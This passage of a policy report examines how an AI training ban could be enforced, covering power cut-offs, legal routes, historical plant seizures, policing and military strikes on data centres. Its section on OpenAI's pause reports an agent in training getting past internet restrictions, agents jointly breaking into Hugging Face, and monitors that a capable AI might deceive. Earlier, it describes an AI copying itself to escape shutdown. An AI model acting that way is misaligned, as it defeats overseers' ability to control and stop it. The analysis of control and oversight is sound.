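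Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderate case because they think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. They also accept that cutting the power would probably fail against a system that could copy itself to other machines faster than officials could issue an order. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly says that strong systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". An electrical shutdown would therefore help only with a system dangerous enough to justify closing a building but still confined to places officials can identify.

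Even then, the paper lists five reasons an order to cut the power could fail, including the difficulty of locating the agent, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and the data centre's backup power.

### Backup generators and private power stations

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power, as they are designed to do. Batteries take over immediately, and diesel generators then run for as long as they have fuel.

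At the speed assumed earlier for large runs, a site with 100,000 H100s and two days' fuel could perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after losing grid power. That is seven times the draft treaty's limit and about 70 per cent of the House bill's threshold. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the site would need roughly ten tank trucks of diesel a day to keep running after that. Officials could easily see and stop those deliveries.

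Some data centres do not need the grid. *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (Fowlie, 2026) reports that about 2 gigawatts of off-grid generation already powers American data centres, citing a tracker run by the research firm Cleanview. That would be enough for about 2 million H100s, though not all of these sites run AI chips. AI companies pay extra for off-grid power because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*.

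Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that companies plan about another 90 gigawatts of on-site power at 59 data centres. Much of this may never be built, because local opposition and doubts about reliability threaten the largest projects. Only a smaller group of sites is meant to run mainly on its own power. An order to the electricity company would do little to shut those sites down, so officials would have to deal with the gas supplier or the operator.

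Recent rules for disconnecting data centres make backup power more important. In June 2025 Texas passed a law directing regulators to set standards for disconnecting large electricity users during grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. PJM, the largest American grid operator, has proposed forcing data centres onto backup generators when supplies run dangerously low, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*.

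During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents could run air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The department had by then issued six emergency authorisations since May, but grid operators said they had not yet needed to use them (Spotlight PA, 2026).

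These measures show that governments are willing to take a data centre off the grid. But the measures are meant to free electricity for other customers, and they work best if the data centre keeps running on its own generators. An owner who expects more such orders has good reason to install larger generators and store more fuel, which would also make it harder to stop the computers by cutting the power.

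### Which laws officials could use

An American electricity company generally has to serve every customer in its area and may disconnect one only for approved reasons, such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), the Brown researchers found that the rules do not cover suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, or software in one building harming people thousands of miles away.

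Officials have several other powers, but Congress wrote none of them for this purpose.

| Legal route | What it permits | How fast it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge can order a company to stop | A day at best, months if contested | The government must show a legal basis |
| Export controls | Officials can require a licence before foreigners get access to a technology | Immediately, by letter | Does not forbid use by Americans |
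| Emergency economic powers | The president can freeze foreign-linked property and transactions | Immediately after declaring an emergency | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | The president can put defence orders first and allocate materials and facilities | Days or weeks | Meant to secure production |
| Federal Power Act | The Energy Secretary can order generation and delivery of electricity in an emergency | Hours | Meant to keep electricity flowing |
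| Communications Act | The president can close wire communication facilities | Immediately after proclaiming war or a threat of war | Untested against the internet |

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown if companies do not act voluntarily. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing the other side. But the government's lawyers must first establish which law applies and whom to sue. In the paper's example, the defendant could be the developer, the firm that adapted the model, the building's operator or the electricity company. Heatmap News reports that the researchers worry the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere before the process is complete.

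Emergency economic powers would be most useful against a foreign-owned cluster in the United States. They would be much weaker against an American company that trained models in Texas with American money. The Defense Production Act might let a president reserve a data centre for government work, which would displace a training run without cutting the power. A judge could well object if the government only wanted the machines to sit idle. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

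The power to close communications is even less suitable for a ban. The provision dates from long before the internet, and the paper describes the legal powers available for forcing a data centre offline as ill-suited, untested or both. Cutting outside connections also would not stop a training run, which does not need them.

### The export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed how quickly the federal government can stop a model when its developer cooperates. At 5.21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company would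 disable both models for every customer. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this rather than try to separate users by nationality.

The government was worried that a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, might allow hostile users to exploit Fable's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that other companies' models could do the same things. It complied with the legal order anyway, apparently within an evening. Before the order, its chief executive, Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited by Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

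The department could act this fast because export-control law lets it send a company an "is informed" letter. As Lawfare explains, the letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Export-control law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

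It is less certain that the law covers access to an AI model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export controls. A Harvard Law Review essay questions whether a foreigner's potential use of a model counts as a "release" of technology, since the department has said that potential access does not. Anthropic negotiated instead of waiting for a court to decide.

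The suspension lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a selected group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its leading models before release.

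The government had unusual influence over Anthropic because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and relied heavily on federal contracts, so a long dispute would have been expensive. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). It objected, however, to making such oversight permanent.

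The case is a limited precedent for a training ban. The order stopped people from using two finished models, but Anthropic's other models stayed available and its data centres kept running. An export rule also gives the government no obvious power to forbid training. A developer could continue training if it kept foreigners away from the new model, although this would badly disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers.

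### OpenAI's pause in September

In September, without a government order, OpenAI stopped one affected training run and then announced that it was pausing all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also paused any use of those models with tools, such as a web browser, that let them act outside a conversation. OpenAI traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents during the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

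The company said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. It is unclear whether it has resumed.

OpenAI had already changed its emergency procedures that summer, after its agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reports that the company now uses an AI monitor to watch for trouble and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown would remove the delay while people decide what to do, but it would depend on a monitor that a capable system might deceive.

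A developer that wants to stop its own training can do so far faster than an electricity company acting under a court order, because it has the passwords and knows which machines belong to the run. But OpenAI decided for itself what the pause covered and what would justify ending it. Under a ban, an outside inspector would have to confirm that training had stopped, and the company could not resume just because it felt confident.

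The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representative Ted Lieu and others introduced in Congress in 2026, would give the government some of this control. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, according to Lieu's office. Companies would have to maintain the technical means to slow, suspend or stop their systems. DW explains that the company would carry out the shutdown through its own software, not a physical switch. The bill would therefore strengthen the third rung but offer little help once the developer had lost control. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

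### What changes under a ban

A training ban would make it much easier to find the right building, because the largest training runs need far bigger sites than the finished models in the white paper do. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a list of 403 very large American data centres that Harvard researchers compiled from satellite images. Their data end in April 2025, and the study's lead author told CBS News, in *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*, that the number of large sites has since more than doubled. Many of these sites do work other than AI training. A statute could require owners to declare their AI chips, but that would not by itself reveal a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips.

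A large training run would also be harder to move quickly than a finished model, which can be copied to another machine as a file, because the run can continue elsewhere only if another big cluster is ready for it. The owner could still save the partly trained model and finish training it abroad, so the authorities would need to secure the saved files or have other countries close their clusters too.

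Congress could also fill the gaps in the law by passing a statute that forbids training runs above the threshold, names the officials who enforce it and requires data centre operators to obey their orders. The statute could let an official order an electricity company to disconnect a site, and could protect that company from lawsuits. Judges would then have a specific law to enforce, and a restraining order against a known violator might take a day or two.

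Advance notice has drawbacks, however. Owners could ask a court to suspend the statute before it took effect, or demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The government would probably argue that it was regulating a dangerous activity and had taken nothing. If a judge suspended the law for a year, owners could finish training runs or ship their chips abroad in the meantime, as China's Bitcoin miners did with their machines. Congress could reduce this risk by freezing new large training runs and exports of installed chips from the day the bill became law, though a court could suspend the freeze too.

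With a statute in place, officials would order the developer to stop the run, then order the data centre's operator to shut down the machines if the developer refused. They would rarely need to start by cutting the power. Monitoring electricity use would be more useful, as a check on compliance. A site with 100,000 H100s uses about 100 megawatts, so a company could not plausibly claim to have switched it off while it steadily drew that much power. This check would fail at sites that generate their own power, unless the law also required them to report their fuel use. It also could not distinguish training from inference.

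Backup power would be less of an obstacle than in the paper's scenario, because a company would have to openly defy a court to run its generators. Its executives would risk fines and prison, so most would probably obey. But a determined owner with a private gas supply could keep training after the electricity company had disconnected the site. Officials would then have to stop the gas or send people into the building.

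Closing a whole building would also affect companies that had done nothing wrong. In a colocation centre, a hospital's or bank's servers may be in the same hall as the forbidden cluster. An order to remove or disable only one customer's machines would avoid that damage, but enforcing it would require the operator's help or officers who can identify the right machines.

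## Soldiers and police who would carry out a seizure

The US government has often sent officials, and sometimes soldiers, into private plants whose owners or workers defied it. During the Second World War it seized 64 factories, railways and transit systems, mostly because labour disputes threatened war production (Laurie and Cole, 1997, *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders 1877–1945*, an official Army history). The War Department carried out 29 of the seizures, affecting two million workers. These seizures are a useful precedent for taking over a data centre, although the government wanted the plants to keep running.

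### North American Aviation, 1941

In June 1941 a strike closed North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, which made almost a fifth of the country's military aircraft. The local branch of the United Auto Workers had called the strike without its national leaders' approval, and 2,000 pickets put 11,000 people out of work. On the morning of 9 June, police used tear gas to clear a path for employees who wanted to return. Fighting broke out, and the 100 officers lost control of the crowd. In *Executive Order 8773*, Roosevelt (1941) cited the national emergency he had proclaimed two weeks earlier and directed the War Department to take over the plant.

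About 2,500 soldiers with loaded rifles and bayonets dispersed the pickets within half an hour, causing only minor injuries. By noon 1,200 people were back at work. The Army's commander at the plant telegraphed "Strike broken wide open", according to Papers Past's *Army Takes Over Plant*. The strikers voted the next day to return. *It Took 3,000 Bayonets to Push the Picket Line Back* (Wilson, 1941), a report for a left-wing newspaper that supported the strikers, said they were not demoralised and expected to win in the end.

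Most employees had never sympathised with the strike. The company wanted its plant open, so it had little reason to challenge the order in court. Its managers kept their jobs, while the Army took charge of labour relations and had the final say on federal contracts. Roosevelt ended government control on 2 July, after just over three weeks.

The Army had more trouble when managers defied the government. Air Associates, a small maker of aircraft parts in New Jersey, refused to reinstate union members when a federal mediation board told it to. In October 1941 the Army sent 2,000 soldiers and had the strikers back at work within two days. But it took two months to return the business, because the War Department first had to press the company's directors to remove the president and vice-president. At S. A. Woods, a munitions company in Massachusetts, the owner would not cooperate at all. The War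 Department brought in a Texan company to run the plants and kept control of them from August 1942 until August 1945.

### Montgomery Ward, 1944

Montgomery Ward sold goods by mail order and through 600 stores. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract at the company's Chicago warehouse, despite an order from the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labour disputes. The workers struck on 12 April 1944, and on 25 April Roosevelt ordered the secretary of commerce to seize the company's Chicago facilities.

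*Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) recounts how an under secretary of commerce and a government lawyer called on Avery the following morning, joined later by a US marshal, eight deputies and almost four dozen soldiers. Avery still refused to cooperate, and on 27 April the attorney general, Francis Biddle, had soldiers carry him out of his office. Newspapers across the country printed a photograph of his removal on their front pages. About 60 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. Avery continued to manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government returned the company on 9 May, after the union had completed an election and before a judge had ruled on the seizure, according to the American Heritage Center (2018).

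After a strike at the company's Detroit facilities in December, the government seized its operations in nine cities. This time the Army took over and stayed for almost ten months. It had to remove company records and dismiss store managers who would not cooperate. A district judge ruled the seizure illegal but left the Army in place during the appeal.

The appeal depended on the meaning of "production". The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize facilities equipped for the "production" of goods useful to the war, and Montgomery Ward mainly sold goods. The appeals court decided that production included handling and transporting goods, and upheld the seizure. The war ended before the Supreme Court could hear the case, so the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and had the case dismissed. A company accused of breaking a training ban could also dispute the law's wording,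 for instance by claiming that it had only modified an existing model.

### The steel mills, 1952

President Truman seized most US steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War and a few hours before a national strike was due to begin. He gave the order to the secretary of commerce, who told each company's president to keep running its mills for the government. Truman sent no soldiers. The companies obeyed under protest and went to court, and the union called off its strike.

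A district judge ruled for the companies on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day. The government therefore kept the mills until 2 June, when the Supreme Court ruled against it by six votes to three. The workers then went on strike for more than seven weeks.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black of the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that President Truman's power to seize the steel mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and complained that the procedure in one was "much too cumbersome". In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour emergencies. Truman's lawyers therefore relied on the president's general powers as chief executive and commander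 in chief. Black rejected this argument, writing that taking private property to prevent strikes was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

The lawyers had copied much of their argument from the government's briefs in the Montgomery Ward case. Waxman and Weitzman point out that two justices in the majority had defended similar powers while serving as attorney general. One was Robert Jackson, who said in 1941 that the situation at Inglewood looked more like an insurrection than a strike.

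The justices disagreed about how far the ruling went. Louis Fisher's encyclopedia entry on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, notes that only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority from a statute or the Constitution. Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide for judges. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when it has said nothing, and weakest when the president acts against its will.

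Congress has not passed a training ban, so a president who closed a data centre without a statute would at best be in Jackson's uncertain middle category. The owner could also argue that Congress had considered a ban and declined to pass it. That argument was stronger in 1952, because Congress had voted down the power to seize plants, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill has only stayed in committee. Even so, the government would probably lose unless it could show that the danger was immediate.

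A statute would give the government a much stronger legal basis for a seizure. Black wrote that Congress may authorise the taking of private property for public use and make rules that the president then carries out. Owners could still dispute the compensation or whether the statute covered their site.

Even an unlawful seizure could be useful to the government. Truman held the mills for eight weeks in 1952 before he lost, and a president who closed a data centre would interrupt its training runs for at least as long as the courts took to decide. But the government would have lost the mills after three weeks if a higher court had not suspended the district judge's order.

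### Why some seizures ended quickly

| Seizure | Who was defying the government | Who went in | How long control lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American Aviation, June 1941 | Strikers | About 2,500 soldiers | 3 weeks |
| Air Associates, October 1941 | Managers | 2,000 soldiers | 2 months |
| S. A. Woods, August 1942 | Owner | Army officers, with troops as guards | 3 years |
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | Chairman | Officials, 9 marshals and deputies, almost 50 soldiers | 2 weeks |
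| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | Chairman | Army | Almost 10 months |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | Union about to strike | Officials only | 8 weeks |

The government entered every one of these plants, but how long it had to stay depended largely on the managers. The first Montgomery Ward seizure was short only because the government gave up while Avery was still resisting.

Most seizures needed no show of force. In October 1943 the War Department issued a manual that standardised them. A small team of specialists arrived a day early and met the local Army command. After the White House announced the seizure, the team leader visited the company's executives, showed them the documents and asked for their cooperation, while colleagues raised the American flag and put up notices. The team leader decided whether to call for troops. At one company in 1944, the department told its representative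 to withdraw if he met resistance. After 1943 the department used combat troops only once, when white transit workers in Philadelphia went on strike because they objected to black drivers.

Closing a data centre would be simpler than the wartime seizures because the government would not have to keep anything in production, which was why the Army needed a replacement company at S. A. Woods. But in the wartime disputes either the workers or the managers usually wanted the government to step in. If a data centre closed, the company would lose its revenue and the staff would lose their jobs, so neither would have much reason to help.

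### Who may enter a data centre

Training a large model is not a crime in the United States, so nobody could lawfully force their way into a data centre today just to stop it. Federal agents normally need the owner's consent or a warrant, and a judge will issue a search warrant only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Agents investigating chip smuggling could already get a warrant. Under a training ban, they could also get one to investigate a banned training run, and US marshals could enforce a judge's order to close the site. Congress could also authorise routine inspections, for which judges usually require less evidence.

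Local police could enter a site with a warrant to enforce state law, and could keep order outside while federal agents worked. The federal government could ask them for more help but could not compel it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not order state and local officers to administer a federal programme. Two sheriffs had brought the case because a federal law required them to do background checks on gun buyers.

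The National Guard usually answers to state governors, who can use it for police work if state law allows. The president can call it into federal service in some circumstances, but it then comes under the same restrictions as regular troops. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let President Trump deploy the Guard around Chicago while a lawsuit continued, because his administration had not identified any legal authority for the military to enforce the law there.

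The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the Army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. The main exception is the Insurrection Act. It lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection, or when resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. He must first order the people resisting to disperse. According to Laurie and Cole, Army planners in 1923 thought troops should be used only after state and local forces had failed, but accepted that the president could act directly if people were breaking federal law.

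A company's refusal to obey a closure order would probably not meet that test while marshals could still arrest its executives. The case for troops would be stronger if armed guards or a crowd had driven the marshals away. A few dozen federal officers, about as many people as went to remove Avery, should be enough for most sites. Closing several hundred sites on the same day would stretch federal agencies much further, and they would need help from states that might not want to give it.

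### Whether officers would obey

Most research on refusal concerns soldiers who face crowds. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. About 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that this is partly because large, peaceful crowds include soldiers' relatives and neighbours, which makes soldiers more likely to disobey or change sides.

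Critics have questioned both the data and the explanation. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the dataset left out many campaigns, and that the results change when campaigns involving riots are counted separately. It is also hard to tell cause from effect. People may join a protest because they see soldiers wavering, in which case the large crowd is partly a result of disloyalty in the army.

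These findings are more relevant to a chip factory than to an American data centre. A factory may employ thousands of people, and the local police sent to close it would know some of them. If the workers and their families blocked the gates peacefully, an officer might well hesitate to use force against them for the sake of a treaty negotiated in Washington and Beijing. The findings have little bearing on a data centre, where officers would mostly meet technicians and lawyers, and the neighbours might be glad to see it close.

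Officers can also leave a law unenforced without openly refusing. A Colorado law lets judges temporarily take guns away from people they consider dangerous. Many sheriffs objected to it, and 37 counties called themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries". In 2022 the Associated Press counted 45 such orders in those counties over two years, about a fifth fewer per resident than in the rest of the state. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the sheriffs' language, and some of it may be due to residents who never asked for an order. Sheriffs in counties that depend on a data centre for tax revenue might be similarly half-hearted about enforcing a ban. They could fail to pass on a tip about a hidden cluster, for example, though they could not stop federal agents from closing a known site.

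During the war, the best-documented reluctance came from the top of the War Department. Secretary of War Henry Stimson pleaded with Roosevelt not to send soldiers to Montgomery Ward, arguing that the Army must not have to "act as clerks" in a department store. The department carried out 25 seizures between November 1943 and July 1945. It had objected to taking charge of ten of them, but the White House overruled it. If the armed forces disliked a training ban, their leaders would probably also argue against it beforehand, which could delay an order or narrow it considerably.

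### Few sites and few owners

There are good reasons to expect the police to comply. Large data centres are few and can't be moved, and their owners are unlikely to resist by force because most are companies with shareholders, bank loans and executives who want to avoid prison. Gun laws are far harder to enforce, because tens of millions of American households own guns and an officer may have to confront a neighbour at home. Taking someone's gun can also make them feel less safe, whereas closing a data centre doesn't threaten anyone's sense of personal safety.

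The comparison with a gun law is less reassuring under a strict ban. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence and domestic law-enforcement agencies find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Officers would then have to visit universities and small companies, many of which had bought their chips legally for harmless work. They would still deal with far fewer people than under a gun law, but more owners could win sympathy from a local judge or newspaper.

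Officers can clear a building quickly, but they would also need technicians to identify the right machines and to shut down thousands of servers without losing customers' data. Technicians who expected to lose their jobs might refuse to help. The government could hire people from another operator, much as the War Department did at S. A. Woods, or pay the existing staff to stay for the shutdown. The 1943 act made it a crime to interfere with workers in a seized plant, and a training ban could protect cooperative technicians in the same way. The problem seems manageable with planning, but serious if officials arrive without warning and without anyone who knows the site.

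The companies' political allies are a bigger obstacle. Avery was one unpopular executive of a retail company, yet both houses of Congress investigated his removal, and a senator from Roosevelt's own party asked whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". AI companies have closer allies in government, including President Trump, who opposes strict regulation of the industry. A ban could become law only after those allies lost power or changed their minds. They might regain influence later, so officers are less likely to risk a confrontation over an order they expect the next administration to cancel.

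### The armed forces as customers

The armed forces have their own reasons to want AI development to continue. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A training ban would let the military keep using its current models but deprive commanders of better ones, and they would worry that a rival was secretly building them.

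A government that depends on a company is also less able to punish it. In August 1943 Roosevelt issued an order that let officials withhold contracts and materials from companies that defied the War Labor Board. Laurie and Cole judge that the order "failed completely", partly because officials could not use it against large contractors without damaging war production. The Defense Department would face the same difficulty if it threatened to cancel the contract of a company whose models it relied on every day.

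Military clusters would legally be the easiest to close, since the president commands the armed forces and needs no warrant to order them to stop a training run. But it would be very hard for outsiders to check that the armed forces had obeyed. Exempting military clusters would make generals less likely to obstruct a ban, but it would also give China a good reason to demand the same exemption for its army.

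## Military strikes on data centres abroad

A government can send marshals or soldiers into a data centre on its own territory, but not into one in a country that has refused to join the ban. If sanctions and chip embargoes fail against such a country, the remaining options are sabotage and military attack. People have argued about both since 2023, mostly by analogy with nuclear weapons. More direct evidence came in March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

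### The dispute over one sentence

In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, other states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Vice wrote that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical AI catastrophe more than the nuclear war his proposals might cause. Others accused him of calling for nuclear strikes.

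Yudkowsky replied on Twitter that he meant a conventional attack, and that he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He thought the allies should destroy the data centre even at the risk that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He wanted them to announce this well in advance, because he believes uncertainty about what would make other countries fight helped start both world wars.

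Yudkowsky's reply deals with the charge of nuclear first use, but the threat would still apply to states that had never signed the treaty. He concedes that most treaties bind only their members and that this one would be extraordinary. Critics ask what the United States would do if China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless it banned AI research within six months. It would almost certainly refuse, since giving in would invite further demands, and it would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. Critics also worry that false intelligence could lead to an attack on a cluster that does not exist, much as false claims about Iraq's weapons led to war in 2003.

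Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. Suppose a training run has a probability *p* of killing everyone, and a strike would prevent this with probability *s* but start a nuclear war with probability *q*. If that war would kill a fraction *k* of humanity, the strike saves lives on average only if *p* × *s* is greater than *q* × *k*. If *s* and *k* are both one half, somebody who puts *p* at 10 per cent should accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, and somebody who puts it at 1 per cent should accept no more than 1 per cent. This ignores future generations, and counting them would give extinction more weight. Nobody can measure *p*, but past strikes give some idea of *s*.

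### When the draft treaty would allow force

Scher and colleagues turned Yudkowsky's sentence into a legal procedure. Under Article XII of their draft treaty, any member could act if it had credible evidence that somebody was developing superintelligence or about to start. It could act against members, former members and states that had never joined. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy AI hardware.

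The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, limit harm to civilians where practical, and stop once the danger had passed. The attacker could not use it to take territory or change a government. It would also have to publish a statement explaining what it was attacking and what would make it stop.

Other members would promise not to retaliate, but this promise would offer the least protection against a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. The Executive Council would review each attack only afterwards. If the Council decided by consensus, as it does on inspections, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

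The draft's dispute procedure gives an accused member 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough to persuade other members to wait for a ruling before attacking. But a frightened government might not wait, because on the draft's figures 100,000 H100s could perform about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in five days, 40 times the treaty's limit.

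The legal argument is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. When Israel claimed self-defence after bombing an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. The treaty could change its members' obligations to each other, but it could not remove the rights of states that did not join.

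Scher and colleagues considered leaving out any mention of force, as similar agreements often do. They included it because they think an explicit threat deters better, and because written limits may prevent abuse. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but only to show that states carry out such attacks, not that the attacks work.

### Mutual sabotage as a deterrent

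*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states can already threaten each other's AI projects without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because states would cheat on a treaty unless it was backed by verification and the threat of force.

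Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens every other state, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it finishes, and they are able to because large data centres are difficult to protect. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could still interfere during construction. A state that understands this will not attempt to dominate the others, because it will expect to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

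They describe a ladder of increasingly hostile steps: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks are "likely unnecessary" because the earlier steps would usually be enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues intend such a standoff to be temporary and accept that it would need careful management. They argue that governments should publicise the escalation ladder, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, and should build data centres far from cities. Governments should also agree not to fortify the data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that serves ordinary users.

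MAIM sets no limit on computation and allows training to continue until a rival feels threatened enough to attack, so it is not a ban. But supporters of a ban might have little else to rely on if a great power refused to join.

The main published criticisms concern what would trigger an attack and whether it would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, accepts the account of why states would feel threatened but argues that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. An AI project can become dangerous through a better method that nobody outside the laboratory sees, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that a state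 may not know who sabotaged it, and that its ability to retaliate is uncertain. Nuclear deterrence depended on both sides being sure who had attacked and that the victim could retaliate.

Hidden clusters make strikes harder, because an attacker has to find a site before it can hit it. If a state spreads its chips over many sites, the attacker also has to disable most of those sites before the state can move its work.

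An attack can also come too late, because destroying the data centre that trained a finished model would leave any copies untouched. A rival would therefore have to attack early, when the evidence is weakest and the project may look much like any other. If AI systems start to automate research, the time between a clear warning and a finished system could shrink to weeks. MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state from making further progress.

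Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats a stable deterrent. They are probably right that a frightened government would consider sabotage. But the threat prevents a dangerous training run only if the other side believes the attack will come in time and succeed.

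### What happened to Amazon's data centres

The strikes in the Gulf were part of a wider war in which Iran retaliated against Israel and several Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it. On 1 March 2026, drones hit two data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting.

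Amazon's estimate of the recovery time kept growing. On 3 March it expected to need at least a day to restore power and connections. On 30 April it said that repairs would take several months, and its status page still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that by mid-September Amazon could not restore its Bahrain operation or one of its three zones in the UAE. A zone is a group of one or more data centres, and cloud companies run several in each region so that the others can take over if one fails. In Bahrain the war disrupted a second zone in April, which was more than the system was designed to withstand.

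Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost their data permanently. But most customers in Bahrain had already moved, because AWS began advising them to leave after the first strike, about a month before the second zone failed. According to daily.dev, the Dubai ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its services overnight, and AWS had waived $150 million in charges by early May.

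The strikes therefore put the equipment out of use for at least six months, but they interrupted much of the work only briefly. Amazon could move its customers because it had working data centres in other countries. A state with most of its AI chips in one large cluster could not move a training run in this way. But it could keep copies of the partly trained model elsewhere and resume training once it had enough chips.

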